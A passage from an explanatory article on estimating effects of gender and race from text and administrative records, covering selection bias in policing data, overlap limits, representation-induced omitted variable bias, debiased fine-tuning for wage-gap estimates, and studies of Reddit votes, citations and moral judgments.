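| Force per recorded stop | 37% | 23% |
| Force per person seen | 11% | 14% |

The records contain only the stops, and they seem to show a bias against white civilians. Comparing stops of equal seriousness removes that gap and gives an effect of zero. But more minority civilians experienced force, because 300 of them were in stops that would not have happened if they had been white.

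Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, show that this bias persists even when race is as good as random given the recorded circumstances. They assume that officers record every use of force and never stop a white person where they would let a minority person pass. The effect of race on force among stopped minority civilians is then

(raw gap in force per stop) + ρ × (force per stop of white civilians),

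where ρ is the share of minority stops that would not have happened to a white person. In the example ρ is 300/600, so the effect is −13.3 + 0.5 × 36.7, or 5 points.

Any value of ρ from zero to just below one could fit the police records, so the answer depends on evidence from outside them. When Knox and colleagues reanalysed about five million stops in New York from 2003 to 2013, they took a value of ρ from earlier research. They estimated that 39% of the force used against Black and Hispanic civilians was discriminatory, compared with 10% in an analysis that ignored bias in stopping. Their later *Corrigendum* concerns the values of ρ behind one table of results, so the exact size of this difference deserves some caution.

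Gaebler and colleagues are more optimistic because they ask only how the prosecutor's perception of race affects charging among people already arrested. This requires subset ignorability, the assumption that among arrested people with the same file, perceived race is unrelated to the potential charging decisions. If overlap also holds, the adjustment formula applies unchanged to the arrested cases, even if the arrests were discriminatory. In the felony arrests they studied in a large American county, prosecutors charged 51% of men and 45% of women. Adjusting for the recorded facts of the case reduced the gap to 2.5 points.

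The disagreement is partly about which effect to estimate and partly about which records are good enough. Knox and colleagues also consider the narrower effect, but in policing the same officer makes the stop and decides on force, and the officer's suspicion, which the data don't record, influences both decisions. Gaebler and colleagues agree that estimation is hard when the same person makes both decisions. It is much easier when a prosecutor works from a file.

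A text model trained only on proposals that passed a screening can at best estimate how reviewers treated those proposals. The estimate leaves out any discrimination by the screeners. Stricter screening of women can also hide a later penalty against them, as in Traag's example of university hiring, unless the text reveals that the women's proposals that passed are stronger.

### When the text gives the author away

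A richer text seems to protect better against unmeasured confounding, but it also predicts the author's gender better. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes this tension. Let e(C) be the probability that a case with the record C has the attribute. Estimators with good guarantees need e(C) to lie between some small number η and 1 − η for every case. The paper proves that no classifier can then guess the attribute correctly more than a share 1 − η of the time. A researcher can use this result as a test. If software guesses the author's gender from the text with 98% accuracy, η can be at most 0.02.

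They also prove a limit on how many comparable cases there can be. The share of cases with e(C) between η and 1 − η is at most

(1 − accuracy of the best classifier) / η.

A text can reveal its author's gender even if no single word does. Suppose that 400 features of a text, such as particular words and turns of phrase, are independent of each other given the author's gender, and that each occurs in 55% of women's texts and 45% of men's. Together they identify the author's gender about 98% of the time. By the formula, at most about 22% of texts can then have a probability between 10% and 90%, and in this example only about 7% do.

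The usual response is to drop the cases without counterparts and estimate the effect on the rest. This changes the question, because the remaining posts come from women who write like men and men who write like women, and readers may react differently to a name on those posts than on others. Without trimming, the estimate depends heavily on a few unusual cases. If only one post in a hundred of a certain kind carries a man's name, chance variation in how that post did can greatly change the estimate for that kind of post.

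A model still returns a prediction when the data contain no comparable cases. Suppose that a funder has a small third field in which all the applicants were women and 10% succeeded. A model that learned a 3-point penalty for women in the other fields may predict 13% for a man in this one. A model that learned to treat the small field separately may predict 10%. Both models fit the records perfectly, and their predictions differ because of how the programmers built them. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), it is philosophically doubtful whether the missing potential outcome means anything in such cases.

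The overlap problem looks worst when the treatment is a feature of the text itself. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. Anyone who reads the whole email knows whether it is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is always 0 or 1. A study of "feminine" writing style would have the same problem.

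The method relies on the observation that some of an email's wording only marks it as polite and isn't needed to adjust for confounders. It trains a language model to predict each email's outcome twice, once as if the email were polite and once as if it were rude, and keeps only these two predictions. Emails with the same pair of predictions are alike in what matters for the reply, apart from politeness, and some of them may be polite and others rude. A second model estimates the probability of politeness from the pair, and the method uses that probability and the recorded outcomes to correct the first model's predictions.

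Gui and Veitch tested the corrected method on 10,685 Amazon music reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect. They compared it with simply averaging the differences between the first model's two predictions. The 95% confidence intervals from simple averaging contained the true effect in at most 2% of runs. The corrected method's intervals contained it in 57% to 87% of runs, still short of 95%. Among real complaints to an American financial regulator, polite ones were 4 percentage points less likely to get a reply within 15 days. After adjustment, they were 20 points more likely to get one, but the true effect is unknown.

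Summarizing the text works when the violation of overlap is only apparent. If women write nearly all the posts about childbirth, and the topic also affects votes, then the topic is a confounder and the summary must include it. Researchers can check overlap in the data, unlike the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Gaebler and colleagues estimated e(C) for each arrest and found that nearly all of the values were far from 0 and 1.

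### Two worlds with the same records

Making a model larger or training it on more records generally does not remove the need for the assumptions, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Following Pearl, they distinguish three layers of questions: what we see, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case had things been different. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that, for almost every possible set of causal mechanisms, information from one layer is not enough to answer all the questions in the layer above.

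The grant example shows why. In World 1, there are no interviews, and the reviewers mark women's proposals down by 3 points. In World 2, the reviewers ignore names, but the unrecorded interviews described earlier take place. The reviewers fund 46% of applicants who interview well and 31% of the others in field X, and 26% and 11% in field Y.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men funded, field X | 40% | 40% |
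| Women funded, field X | 37% | 37% |
| Men funded, field Y | 20% | 20% |
| Women funded, field Y | 17% | 17% |
| All funded, if every name were a man's | 30% | 28.5% |
| All funded, if every name were a woman's | 27% | 28.5% |

The first four rows show everything the funder's records can show, and they are the same in both worlds. A model trained on the records therefore estimates a 3-point penalty in both, which is right in World 1 and wrong in World 2. Training on four million applications instead of 4,000 would only make that estimate more precise. To tell the worlds apart, the researcher needs information from outside the records, such as interview notes, the results of an experiment that randomizes names, or the knowledge that the funder never interviews anyone.

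The records rule out some answers. Of the 4,000 proposals, 700 carried a man's name and won funding, and 2,000 carried a woman's name. If all had carried men's names, anywhere from none to all of those 2,000 could have won, so the funder would have accepted between 700 and 2,700 proposals, or 17.5% to 67.5%. For women's names the range is 11% to 61%. The effect of a woman's name could therefore be anywhere from a decrease of 56.5 percentage points to an increase of 43.5. Only assumptions can narrow this range much further.

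The theorem's "almost every" allows rare exceptions in which one layer determines the next. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without assumptions, observational data never determine the effects of interventions, so there are no exceptions at that step. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the missing information for one family of systems. A short, fixed-length description is enough to answer every question about observed frequencies, but the description needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the system's size.

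General language models are trained on text that includes reports of experiments and people's explanations of how funders and employers make decisions. The theorem does not prevent a model from using this causal information. A prompted model could in principle answer correctly in World 2 if it had read that this funder relies on interviews. But its answer would depend on whether that account was true and whether the model used it, and a researcher who sees only the two predictions cannot check either.

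## Why can an accurate predictor give the wrong effect?

Suppose that all the assumptions of the previous section hold. The funder never interviews anyone, its records contain everything the reviewers read, and every kind of proposal occurs under both men's and women's names. A text model fitted to these records can still get the effect of the name wrong, because it first compresses each document into a representation, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and predicts from that instead of the full text. Training shapes the list to make the predictions accurate, so a detail that barely improves them may be lost from the list. If that detail affects funding and differs between men's and women's proposals, the estimated effect of the name will include some of the detail's effect.

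### A summary that is right 80% of the time

Suppose that the field is no longer a column in the funder's records, and the model has to work it out from the text. It gets the field right for 80% of proposals, whoever wrote them and whichever field they belong to. Sorting the 4,000 proposals by the field that the model assigns gives these figures:

| | Men: proposals | Men: successes | Women: proposals | Women: successes |
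|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to field X | 1,300 | 500 (38.5%) | 700 | 199 (28.4%) |
| Assigned to field Y | 700 | 200 (28.6%) | 1,300 | 241 (18.5%) |

Of the 1,300 men's proposals in the top row, 1,200 are actually in field X (80% of 1,500) and 100 are in field Y (20% of 500). With success rates of 40% and 20%, they win 480 + 20 = 500 grants. Of the 700 women's proposals in that row, 400 are in field X and 300 are in field Y, and they win 148 + 51 = 199 grants. In both rows, the women's success rate is 10 points below the men's. A researcher who compares proposals with the same assigned field will therefore report a 10-point effect, although the true effect is 3 points.

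The model makes mistakes equally often for men and women, but the mistakes do not cancel out. Of the proposals it assigns to field X, 92% of the men's belong there but only 57% of the women's, because a much larger share of women's proposals come from field Y. The adjusted gap shrinks slowly as accuracy improves. It is still 5.4 points when the model gets the field right 95% of the time, and 3.5 points at 99%.

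The usual measures of predictive accuracy barely reveal this error. Suppose we score each prediction by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting a grant as 1 and a rejection as 0. The average score is 0.192 for a model that has the true field and 0.197 for one that has the 80% summary. The scores are within 3% of each other because most of the variation in who gets funded occurs within fields, where neither model can predict it. Yet the model with the summary gives an effect more than three times the correct one, which the model with the true field gives. Collecting more proposals would not fix this unless the representation also improved.

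### Careers and the unexplained wage gap

Vafa, Athey and Blei studied this problem using real careers in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (2024). They started from CAREER, a model that Vafa, Palikot and colleagues introduced in *CAREER* (2024). It treats a career as a sequence of occupations and years, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words, and compresses it into 64 numbers. Its developers first trained it on 24 million online résumés to predict each person's next job, a step called pretraining. Models built this way are called foundation models. Researchers then fine-tune such a model by continuing its training on a smaller dataset for a particular task, here predicting wages.

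The study estimates the unexplained wage gap, which is the average difference in pay between women and men with the same career history. Let C be the history, and let μ₁(C) and μ₀(C) be the average wages (on a logarithmic scale) of women and men who have it. The unexplained gap is

E[ μ₁(C) − μ₀(C) | A = 1 ],

where A = 1 means that the average is over women's histories. The rest of the raw gap is the explained part, which exists because men and women have different histories. In the grant example, with the field in place of the history, the raw gap of 13 points divides into 3 unexplained and 10 explained.

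Economists have calculated such gaps for decades. *Labor market sorting and the gender pay gap revisited* describes the standard method. Economists fit a linear equation to men's wages, use it to predict what each woman would earn if she were paid like a man with her characteristics, and average the differences between the women's actual wages and these predictions. Because the survey datasets are small, economists usually reduce a career to a few numbers, such as years of experience, and one of 20 to 30 broad occupations, which also loses information. Vafa and colleagues hoped that CAREER would keep more of the relevant information, but they recognized that it could also omit some.

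### A product of two errors

Let λ be the representation of a history. If a researcher compares women and men who have the same λ instead of the same C, the estimated gap differs from the true one by an amount called omitted variable bias. Vafa and colleagues derive an exact formula for it, which can be written as an average over the men in the data:

bias = r × E[ (μ₀(λ) − μ₀(C)) × (o(λ) − o(C)) | A = 0 ].

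Here r is the number of men divided by the number of women, and o is the odds that a person with a given history, or a given representation, is a woman. The first bracket is the error that the representation causes in the men's expected wage, and the second is the error it causes in the odds. The formula multiplies the two errors for each man.

In the grant example r is 1, the outcome is funding, and there are four kinds of men's proposals:

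| True field | Assigned field | Number | Error in funding rate (points) | Error in odds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 1,200 | −1.5 | +0.21 | −0.3 |
| X | Y | 300 | −11.4 | +1.52 | −17.4 |
| Y | X | 100 | +18.5 | −2.46 | −45.4 |
| Y | Y | 400 | +8.6 | −1.14 | −9.8 |

The model assigns 100 of the men's proposals in field Y to field X. Men in field Y succeed 20% of the time, but men whose proposals are assigned to field X succeed 38.5% of the time, so the error in the success rate for these 100 proposals is 18.5 points. The odds that a proposal comes from a woman are 3 in field Y but 0.54 (700 women to 1,300 men) among proposals assigned to field X, so the error in the odds is −2.46. Multiplying the two errors for each of the 2,000 men and averaging the products gives −7.0 points, which turns the true gap of −3 points into an estimate of −10.

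Because the formula multiplies the errors, losing a detail does not bias the effect estimate if the detail is related to only the treatment or only the outcome. If both fields had equal shares of women, a model that confused them would predict funding less accurately but still estimate the name's effect correctly. The estimate would also be correct if the two fields had equal funding rates. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (Veitch, Sridhar and Blei, 2019) had already shown that a representation is good enough if it keeps whatever predicts both the treatment and the outcome. The newer formula also gives the size of the error when some of that information is lost.

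In *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations*, Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026) prove the same kind of identity for a broad class of effects. They point out that training a model to predict the outcome reduces the outcome error but does not control the error in the odds. A representation that kept everything in the text that predicts gender would give the right effect even if it predicted the outcome badly.

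### Conditions for a reliable estimate

Vafa and colleagues prove a theorem about when an estimate based on a representation is reliable. The estimator starts with the difference between each woman's actual wage and the wage that the model predicts for a man with the same representation. It then corrects the average using the model's errors on actual men, giving more weight to men whose careers look like women's. The theorem says that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of people n grows, and that the researcher can calculate a valid confidence interval, if these conditions hold:

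1. The omitted variable bias shrinks faster than 1/√n.
2. One model predicts wages from the representation, and another predicts gender from it. The product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n.
3. The representation settles down to a fixed one as n grows.
4. The researcher trains the models on different people from those in the average, both genders occur with every kind of history, and the wage model's errors stay within some limit.

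Conditions 1 and 2 are hard to meet together. A researcher who kept each person's whole career history would have no omitted variable bias, but there are so many possible histories that no model could learn from a survey how each one relates to wages. A short representation is easier to learn from but leaves more out. Pretraining is appealing because the model may learn from millions of résumés which features of a career matter before it is trained on the survey.

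Researchers cannot check condition 1 directly, because calculating the bias requires knowing the true relationship between full histories and wages, which the representation was meant to make unnecessary.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues suggest a sensitivity analysis instead. They write the bias as a scale that the researcher can estimate, multiplied by three unknown quantities. The first two are how much the lost information would improve the model of the outcome and the model of the treatment. The third is the correlation between the errors this loss causes in the two models. In the grant example the correlation is perfect, because the lost field causes both errors. The researcher sets a plausible maximum for each unknown and reports a range of effects. To judge what is plausible, the researcher can delete information the models do have, such as a column of the records, and see how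 much worse each model gets.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues tried this on the prices of clothes and shoes sold on Amazon, where a 1% price rise lowered an index of demand by about 1.1%. To overturn their conclusion that demand responds strongly to price, the lost information would have had to explain 13.2% of what the outcome model left unexplained, and an equal share on the treatment side. The corresponding figures for deleting the product images and attributes were only 0.17% and 1.8%. In two of the three versions of the analysis, however, the treatment model did better after the deletion, so the benchmark was uninformative in those versions. The benchmark also assumes that the information missing from the data resembles the information that was recorded.

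### Three ways to fine-tune

Vafa and colleagues call their methods debiased fine-tuning. Each one changes the goal of training so that the representation keeps what the estimate needs.

Multi-task fine-tuning trains the model to predict wages and gender at the same time by minimizing a weighted sum of the two prediction errors, and the researcher has to choose the weight on the gender error. Projection fine-tuning avoids that choice by training the model on wages until it stops improving, then on gender, then on wages again. In practice, the researchers stopped after the second round on wages because the results got worse after that.

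Difference-based fine-tuning aims directly at the gap between the groups. It first fits a model m(C) of the average wage for a history, ignoring gender, and a model e(C) of the probability that a person with that history is a woman. It then keeps both fixed and looks for the function τ that minimizes the average of

[ (Y − m(C)) − (A − e(C)) × τ(C) ]².

The grant example shows why this works. In field X, 39.25% of proposals succeed and 25% come from women. Women succeed 37% of the time, 2.25 points below the field's average, and A − e is 0.75 for a woman, so τ must be −2.25/0.75 = −3. Men's success rate is 0.75 points above the average, and A − e is −0.25 for a man, which also gives −3. Field Y gives the same answer. The method suits cases where wages depend on careers in a complicated way but the difference between men's and women's wages is simple, because the final representation only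 has to capture that difference.

### Tests with a known answer

To test the methods on data where they knew the true gap, Vafa and colleagues took real career histories and simulated the genders and wages. They used a much larger network than the one they were testing to convert each history into a representation, then made gender and wages depend on chosen parts of it. They created ten datasets for each of 27 settings, which varied in the size of the true gap, the amount of noise, and how much gender and wages depended on the same parts of the representation.

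On average, debiased fine-tuning estimated the gap more accurately than ordinary fine-tuning to predict wages. The advantage was largest when gender and wages depended on exactly the same features of a career, where the formula predicts the most bias. Projection and difference-based fine-tuning did better than multi-task fine-tuning. When gender and wages depended on entirely different features, there was little bias to remove, and multi-task fine-tuning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in four of the nine settings.

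The estimator with the correction did slightly worse in these tests than simply averaging the differences between the model's predictions. Gui and Veitch found the reverse with simulated review data. A likely reason is that the correction relies on the estimated probability of the treatment, and a poor estimate adds noise. Vafa and colleagues had to estimate that probability from a whole career, while Gui and Veitch estimated it from only two numbers per text.

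Nobody knows the true gap in real data, so the researchers needed another way to choose between methods. They used the difference-based formula above as a score on people held out from training. In the simulations, methods with better scores tended to have smaller errors when gender and wages depended on the same features (the average correlation was about 0.5). When gender and wages depended on different features, the correlation was below 0.1, so the score was nearly useless.

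### The wage gap in survey data

The real data come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed a sample of American families since 1968. Vafa and colleagues used about 91,000 observations of employees aged 25 to 64 from 1990 to 2019, with occupations sorted into 330 categories.

CAREER with ordinary fine-tuning explained 52% of the variation in wages on held-out data, compared with 43% for a standard regression and 46% for CAREER without pretraining. With debiased fine-tuning, CAREER explained 47% using the multi-task method and 50% using projection. A researcher who chose the model with the most accurate wage predictions would therefore have rejected both debiased versions.

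The researchers dropped people whose career made their gender almost certain, with an estimated probability below 1% or above 99%, which left 77,098 observations. Women's hourly wages as a share of men's were then as follows:

| Adjusted for | Method | Women's wages as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 77.5% |
| Summary of career | Linear regression | 88.6% |
| Full career history | Multi-task fine-tuning | 90.7% |
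| Full career history | Projection fine-tuning | 90.4% |
| Full career history | Difference-based fine-tuning | 93.4% |

The researchers prefer the 93.4% figure because the model that produced it scored best on held-out people. If the figure is right, the unexplained gap is 6.6%, compared with 11.4% after the standard adjustment, and career history accounts for more of the gap than the usual summaries suggest.

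To find what the summaries had missed, the researchers grouped similar histories and looked for the groups that best predicted wages. One group was managers who had been computer scientists or engineering technicians. More than 80% were men, and they earned more than other managers. Another group was managers who had been secretaries or bookkeepers, and 79% were women. A model that only has the current occupation would classify both groups as managers.

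The standard errors in the study are only about 0.1 percentage points, but they measure uncertainty with the fine-tuned model held fixed. The three methods' estimates differ by up to 3 points, which better reflects the uncertainty in the answer. With the corrected estimator, the results for full histories were similar, at 90.2% and 90.0%, but the standard errors were around 1 point. Changing the cut-off for dropping people barely changed the results. The published comparison on the survey data has no estimate from ordinary fine-tuning, so it does not show how much the debiasing changed the answer.

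### From an unexplained gap to an effect

Vafa and colleagues state that the unexplained wage gap is "not a causal quantity", even though it has the same formula as the average treatment effect on the treated (the average effect among those who received the treatment). In the accompanying slides, *Decomposing Changes in the Gender Wage Gap over Worker Careers*, Vafa, Blei and Athey also state that such decompositions do not measure discrimination. Debiased fine-tuning brings the estimate closer to the gap that a researcher would find by comparing full histories. Whether that gap is an effect of gender depends on how the histories and wages came about.

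Suppose we want to know how much women lose because their current employer perceives them as women. Veitch and colleagues note that, for text, a direct effect with a mediator held fixed has the same formula as an effect on the treated. The estimate could therefore answer this question, but only under several further assumptions.

For a pay predictor to give the right effect of gender, men and women with the same recorded history would have to be alike in everything else that affects pay, including their hours, skills and tasks. The records are not detailed enough to ensure this. For example, there is no occupational code for an engineering manager, so a manager who used to be an engineer may be doing a different job from other managers, not just bringing different experience to the same job.

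The history would also have to be fixed before the employer could react to the worker's gender. This is doubtful, because the history includes the current job. If an employer promotes men sooner, comparing men and women in the same job leaves out the discrimination in promotions.

If earlier employers held women to a higher standard, equal pay for men and women with the same work history could also hide a penalty, as in Traag's example of university hiring. Selection could have a similar effect because the sample only includes people who worked at least 26 weeks, and some badly paid women may have left work altogether.

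Even if all these assumptions held, the result would be the direct effect for women in the trimmed sample, which leaves out gender's earlier effects on their careers. A richer representation explains more of the gap partly because it captures more of those careers, so a smaller unexplained gap does not mean that discrimination contributed less.

### When the model ignores the label

In the 80% example, the model overstates the effect because it has lost information about the field. A model that has kept all the information in the text can still show no effect when there is one. A researcher can train a single model with the treatment label as one input among many, then change the label to get two predictions. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) calls this an S-learner. The model can put little or no weight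 on the label, which biases the estimated effect towards zero.

This happens because of regularization, which penalizes a model for complexity during training so that it doesn't learn chance patterns. When an input barely improves the predictions, the penalty for using it outweighs the improvement. Suppose that the text of a proposal reveals the applicant's gender 98% of the time, and that reviewers take 3 points off for a woman's name. A model can ignore the name and infer gender from the text, which increases its average squared error by less than one part in ten thousand. If it does, changing the name doesn't change its predictions, and the researcher reports an effect of zero.

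The predictions still include the penalty, because the model now associates it with the way women write. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks (2026)* proves that this happens whenever a model lacks a variable that its other inputs partly predict. Those inputs absorb the predictable part of the variable's effect. In the paper's simulations, the error remained as the training set grew.

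The model may also use the label but assign part of its effect to the text. As an extreme case, suppose nine features of the text match the applicant's gender exactly, and training penalizes the sum of the squared weights. The penalty for producing a 3-point difference is smallest when the name and the nine features contribute 0.3 points each. Changing only the name then moves the prediction by 0.3 points.

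The usual remedy is to prevent the model from ignoring the label. Künzel and colleagues describe the T-learner, which fits one model to the treated cases and another to the untreated ones. Gui and Veitch use a single language model with separate output layers for the two groups. But each part only has to fit its own group well, and the difference between two good fits may be a poor estimate of the effect. In one of Künzel and colleagues' examples, the true effect is the same for everyone, and there are ten treated cases and many untreated ones. The small group has only enough data to fit a straight line, while the large group has enough to fit a curve with jumps, so the estimated effect also jumps. Some newer designs make the two parts share more of the model, but according to *Hybrid Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects (2025)* this again biases their estimates towards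 small effects.

Separate outputs don't protect against confounding either. In Gui and Veitch's simulations with strong confounding and little noise, the true effect was 1.0. Averaging the differences between the two outputs had an average error of 0.38, compared with 0.06 for the version with a correction. The type of model also matters. *Reading Between the Lines (2026)* simulated an online labour market in which text embeddings (representations of text) captured 85% of the variation in a hidden confounder. Boosted decision trees that used those embeddings still overstated the effect by about 24%, while the best neural network came within 1%. The researchers could identify the best network because they had set the true effect, which is unknown in real records.

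A researcher who gets an estimate of zero can test whether the model can detect an effect. They can lower the recorded outcomes of women's proposals by a known amount, say 2 points, and fit the model again. If the estimate doesn't move by about 2 points, the original zero is weak evidence that there is no effect. Passing this test does not rule out lost information, though. With the 80% summary, the estimated penalty would rise from 10 points to 12, as it should, but it would still be 7 points too large.

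## What have studies of gender in real text found, and do the methods agree?

Researchers have applied these methods to Reddit comments, journal articles, and personal stories that strangers judge. In each case, they try to estimate the direct effect of the author's gender on readers' responses, holding the text fixed. The true effects are unknown, so the estimates are only as reliable as their assumptions.

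### Gender labels on Reddit

Reddit is a collection of online forums whose users vote comments up or down. Veitch and colleagues asked whether a "male" label next to a comment, instead of a "female" one, changes the comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes). They used three forums where some users state their gender in a tag beside their username: okcupid, about a dating site; childfree, for people who don't want children; and keto, about a diet. The dataset contains about 90,000 comments that these users wrote in 2018.

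Their model, Causal BERT, adapts an older language model called BERT. They trained it to predict a comment's score, to predict the author's label, and to fill in words that they had hidden from it. Predicting the hidden words helps the representation to keep the meaning of the text. They then dropped comments for which the model was more than 97% sure of the label. The estimated effects of a male label on the logarithm of the score were:

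| | okcupid | childfree | keto |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.18 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Adjusted, averaged over men's comments | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Adjusted, all comments weighted by the predicted chance that a man wrote them | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.01 |

If the logarithms are natural, a male label lowers the score by roughly 10% to 15% in okcupid and childfree, and by very little in keto. The two adjusted rows are estimates of the same quantity from the same trained model, but in okcupid and childfree one formula removes almost half of the raw gap and the other less than a fifth. The standard deviations are 0.04 to 0.05, so chance could account for much of the difference between the two formulas.

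The weakest assumption is that the comment's text captures everything else that differs between men's and women's comments and affects votes. A comment's score also depends on how many people read the discussion and how early the comment appeared, which the text may not reflect. If the tags also show the user's age, changing the label alone does not match any change readers would see.

Veitch and colleagues also tested the method on the same comments with simulated scores and a true effect of 1.00. With moderate confounding, the raw difference was 1.24 and the two adjusted estimates were 1.07 and 1.15. With very strong confounding, the raw difference was 3.48 and the adjusted estimates were 1.14 and 0.94. But with weak confounding and noisy scores, the raw difference was 0.99 and the adjusted estimates were 1.50 and 2.07. Adjusting for text can therefore add more error than it removes, and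 a researcher with real data does not know which case applies.

### Authors' names and citations

Maliniak, Powers and Walter (2013), in *The Gender Citation Gap in International Relations*, found that scholars cite women's articles less than men's, even after controlling for the year, the journal and the content, which research assistants had coded by hand. Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen, in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (2020), tried to replace the hand-coding with a text model. They used 3,201 articles published since 1980, 333 of them written only by women. The treatment was the gender that readers perceive from the authors' names.

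Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a topic model, which describes each article as a mixture of 15 topics, each one a group of words that tend to occur together.
2. Give each article a score for how much its wording, within those topics, resembles the wording of women's articles.
3. Match women's articles with other articles that have similar topics and a similar score, and discard the rest.

Matching on the score alone is not enough, because two texts can be equally likely to come from a woman for different reasons. When Roberts and colleagues matched only on the score, the women's and men's articles became less alike in how often they used quantitative methods. Matching on both the topics and the score made them more alike.

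In the 181 articles that remained after matching, women's articles received about 6.5 fewer citations than comparable articles by men. The hand-coded study had found a gap of 4.7 in a different set of articles, and Roberts and colleagues say that they cannot extend their estimate to the whole field. Good Authority, a political science site, describes a reanalysis of the 2013 data in which the gap was largely limited to highly cited articles. If that is right, an average over 181 articles may depend on a handful of them.

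One advantage of matching is that anyone can read the pairs. One published example pairs a study of why democracies win wars with a study of whether outside intervention prolongs civil wars. Both are statistical studies of conflict, so the comparison seems reasonable. Another pairs an essay on private authority in the global economy with a review of books about South Korean and Taiwanese development. These two seem unlikely to attract the same number of citations, even under the same name.

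Matching on text also leaves out whatever is not in the text, such as whom the authors know. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) studies citations and how strongly first names suggest a gender. It lists readers' perceptions, authors' positions in professional networks and the mix of disciplines as plausible causes of the patterns it found, but does not determine which are responsible. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) instead matches the citing papers, comparing those by men with similar ones by women to see how the gender of the people citing relates to imbalance in their reference lists.

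Writing style is another difficulty. According to *Investigating individual writing style as a contributor to gender gaps in science* (2022), men and women write scientific abstracts differently even when the content is similar, and style is still linked to citations. If a researcher matches only on topics, the estimated effect of the author's name will include some of the effect of style. An estimate of the total effect of being a woman, however, should include the effect of style.

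### Stories judged by strangers

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe their own conflicts and readers vote on whether the author was in the wrong. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) found that readers were more likely to blame authors who described themselves as men. In *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender*, Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2025) asked whether the author's gender caused this difference.

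One study used 33,421 stories from 2014 to 2020 that had enough reader votes and stated the author's age and gender, often in a form such as "F26". The odds of a negative verdict were 2.21 times as high for men as for women. Combined with the study's other totals, this odds ratio implies that readers blamed about 31% of the men and 17% of the women, a gap of 14 percentage points.

One explanation is that readers may judge men more harshly for the same behaviour. Another is that men may post stories in which they behaved worse. To separate these explanations, Betti and colleagues paired stories by men with stories by women. A BERT model estimated the probability that a man wrote each story. Phrases such as "my wife" would reveal the author's gender, so during training the researchers swapped the gendered words in a random half of cases. Paired stories had to have similar estimated probabilities,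 the same broad topic and authors no more than five years apart in age. Among the possible pairs, the researchers chose those with the most similar text embeddings.

With a strict limit on how different the embeddings in a pair could be, the effect was small and not statistically significant. A looser limit gave 699 pairs, in which readers blamed the men 6 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 2 to 10). Most of this difference came from stories about friendship and relationships. In stories about family, the largest topic, there was no significant effect.

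Raters then read a random sample of 100 of these pairs and judged 63 similar. They counted two stories as dissimilar if, for example, the author yelled at a relative in one and the relative yelled at the author in the other. The effect was 3 points among the similar pairs (interval −10 to 16) and 30 points among the dissimilar pairs (interval 14 to 46). Betti and colleagues conclude that the remaining effect comes from bad matches and that the forum's judgments are not biased by gender.

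The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that most of the raw gap disappears when the stories are comparable. The interval for similar pairs includes zero, but it also includes the 6-point effect that the researchers want to explain away, and effects as large as 16 points. The sample is also noisy. The average effect across its two groups is about 13 points, twice the effect in all 699 pairs, and the 30-point effect for dissimilar pairs is twice the raw gap in the whole dataset. The raters' work was also useful because it showed no significant relationship between the distance between two stories' embeddings and how similar people thought the stories were.

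The study has unusually good grounds for claiming to have measured everything that matters, because readers know little about the author beyond what the story says. Its main weakness is that it matches a man's quarrel with his girlfriend to a woman's quarrel with her boyfriend, so the other person's gender changes along with the author's. If readers tend to side with women, or with whoever seems weaker, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the author's gender from that of the other person's. The effect also applies only to the kinds of story that both men and women post, and the 699 pairs include only 6% of the men's stories.

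### Nine methods on the same question

In *Adjusting for Confounders with Text*, Weld, West and colleagues (2020) revisited the Reddit label question with nine models, using Veitch and colleagues' data. Eight combined one of four text summaries, such as word counts or topics, with either a logistic regression or a small neural network. The ninth, SHERBERT, was a version of Causal BERT that can handle long post histories. Each model predicted the author's gender from the text, and the researchers used that prediction to compare similar posts by men and women.

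The models gave different estimates of the effect, and those that predicted the author's gender most accurately tended to give the smallest. These models may adjust more fully, in which case an even better model might give a smaller estimate still. Or they may pick up so many clues to gender that few comparable posts remain, which is the overlap problem that D'Amour and colleagues described. It isn't possible to tell from the real data which explanation is right.

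Accuracy also did not show which estimates to trust in a second experiment, which tested whether people post less after a moderator removes one of their posts. All nine models predicted the treatment about equally well, but some gave a statistically significant effect and others did not.

Weld and colleagues therefore built tests with known answers. They took the real posts of 8,000 Reddit users and divided the users at random into two hidden classes. They then added invented posts, for example about a cancer diagnosis, to the histories of one class. Most of that class received the treatment:

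| | Share treated | Good outcome if treated | Good outcome if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (invented posts) | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Class 2 | 10% | 90% | 90% |

The treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by 80 percentage points in class 1 and has no effect in class 2, so the average effect is 40 points. But the raw difference between treated and untreated users is only 8 points (90% versus 82% have a good outcome), because most untreated users belong to class 2. To estimate the effect correctly, a model has to detect the invented posts among dozens of ordinary ones.

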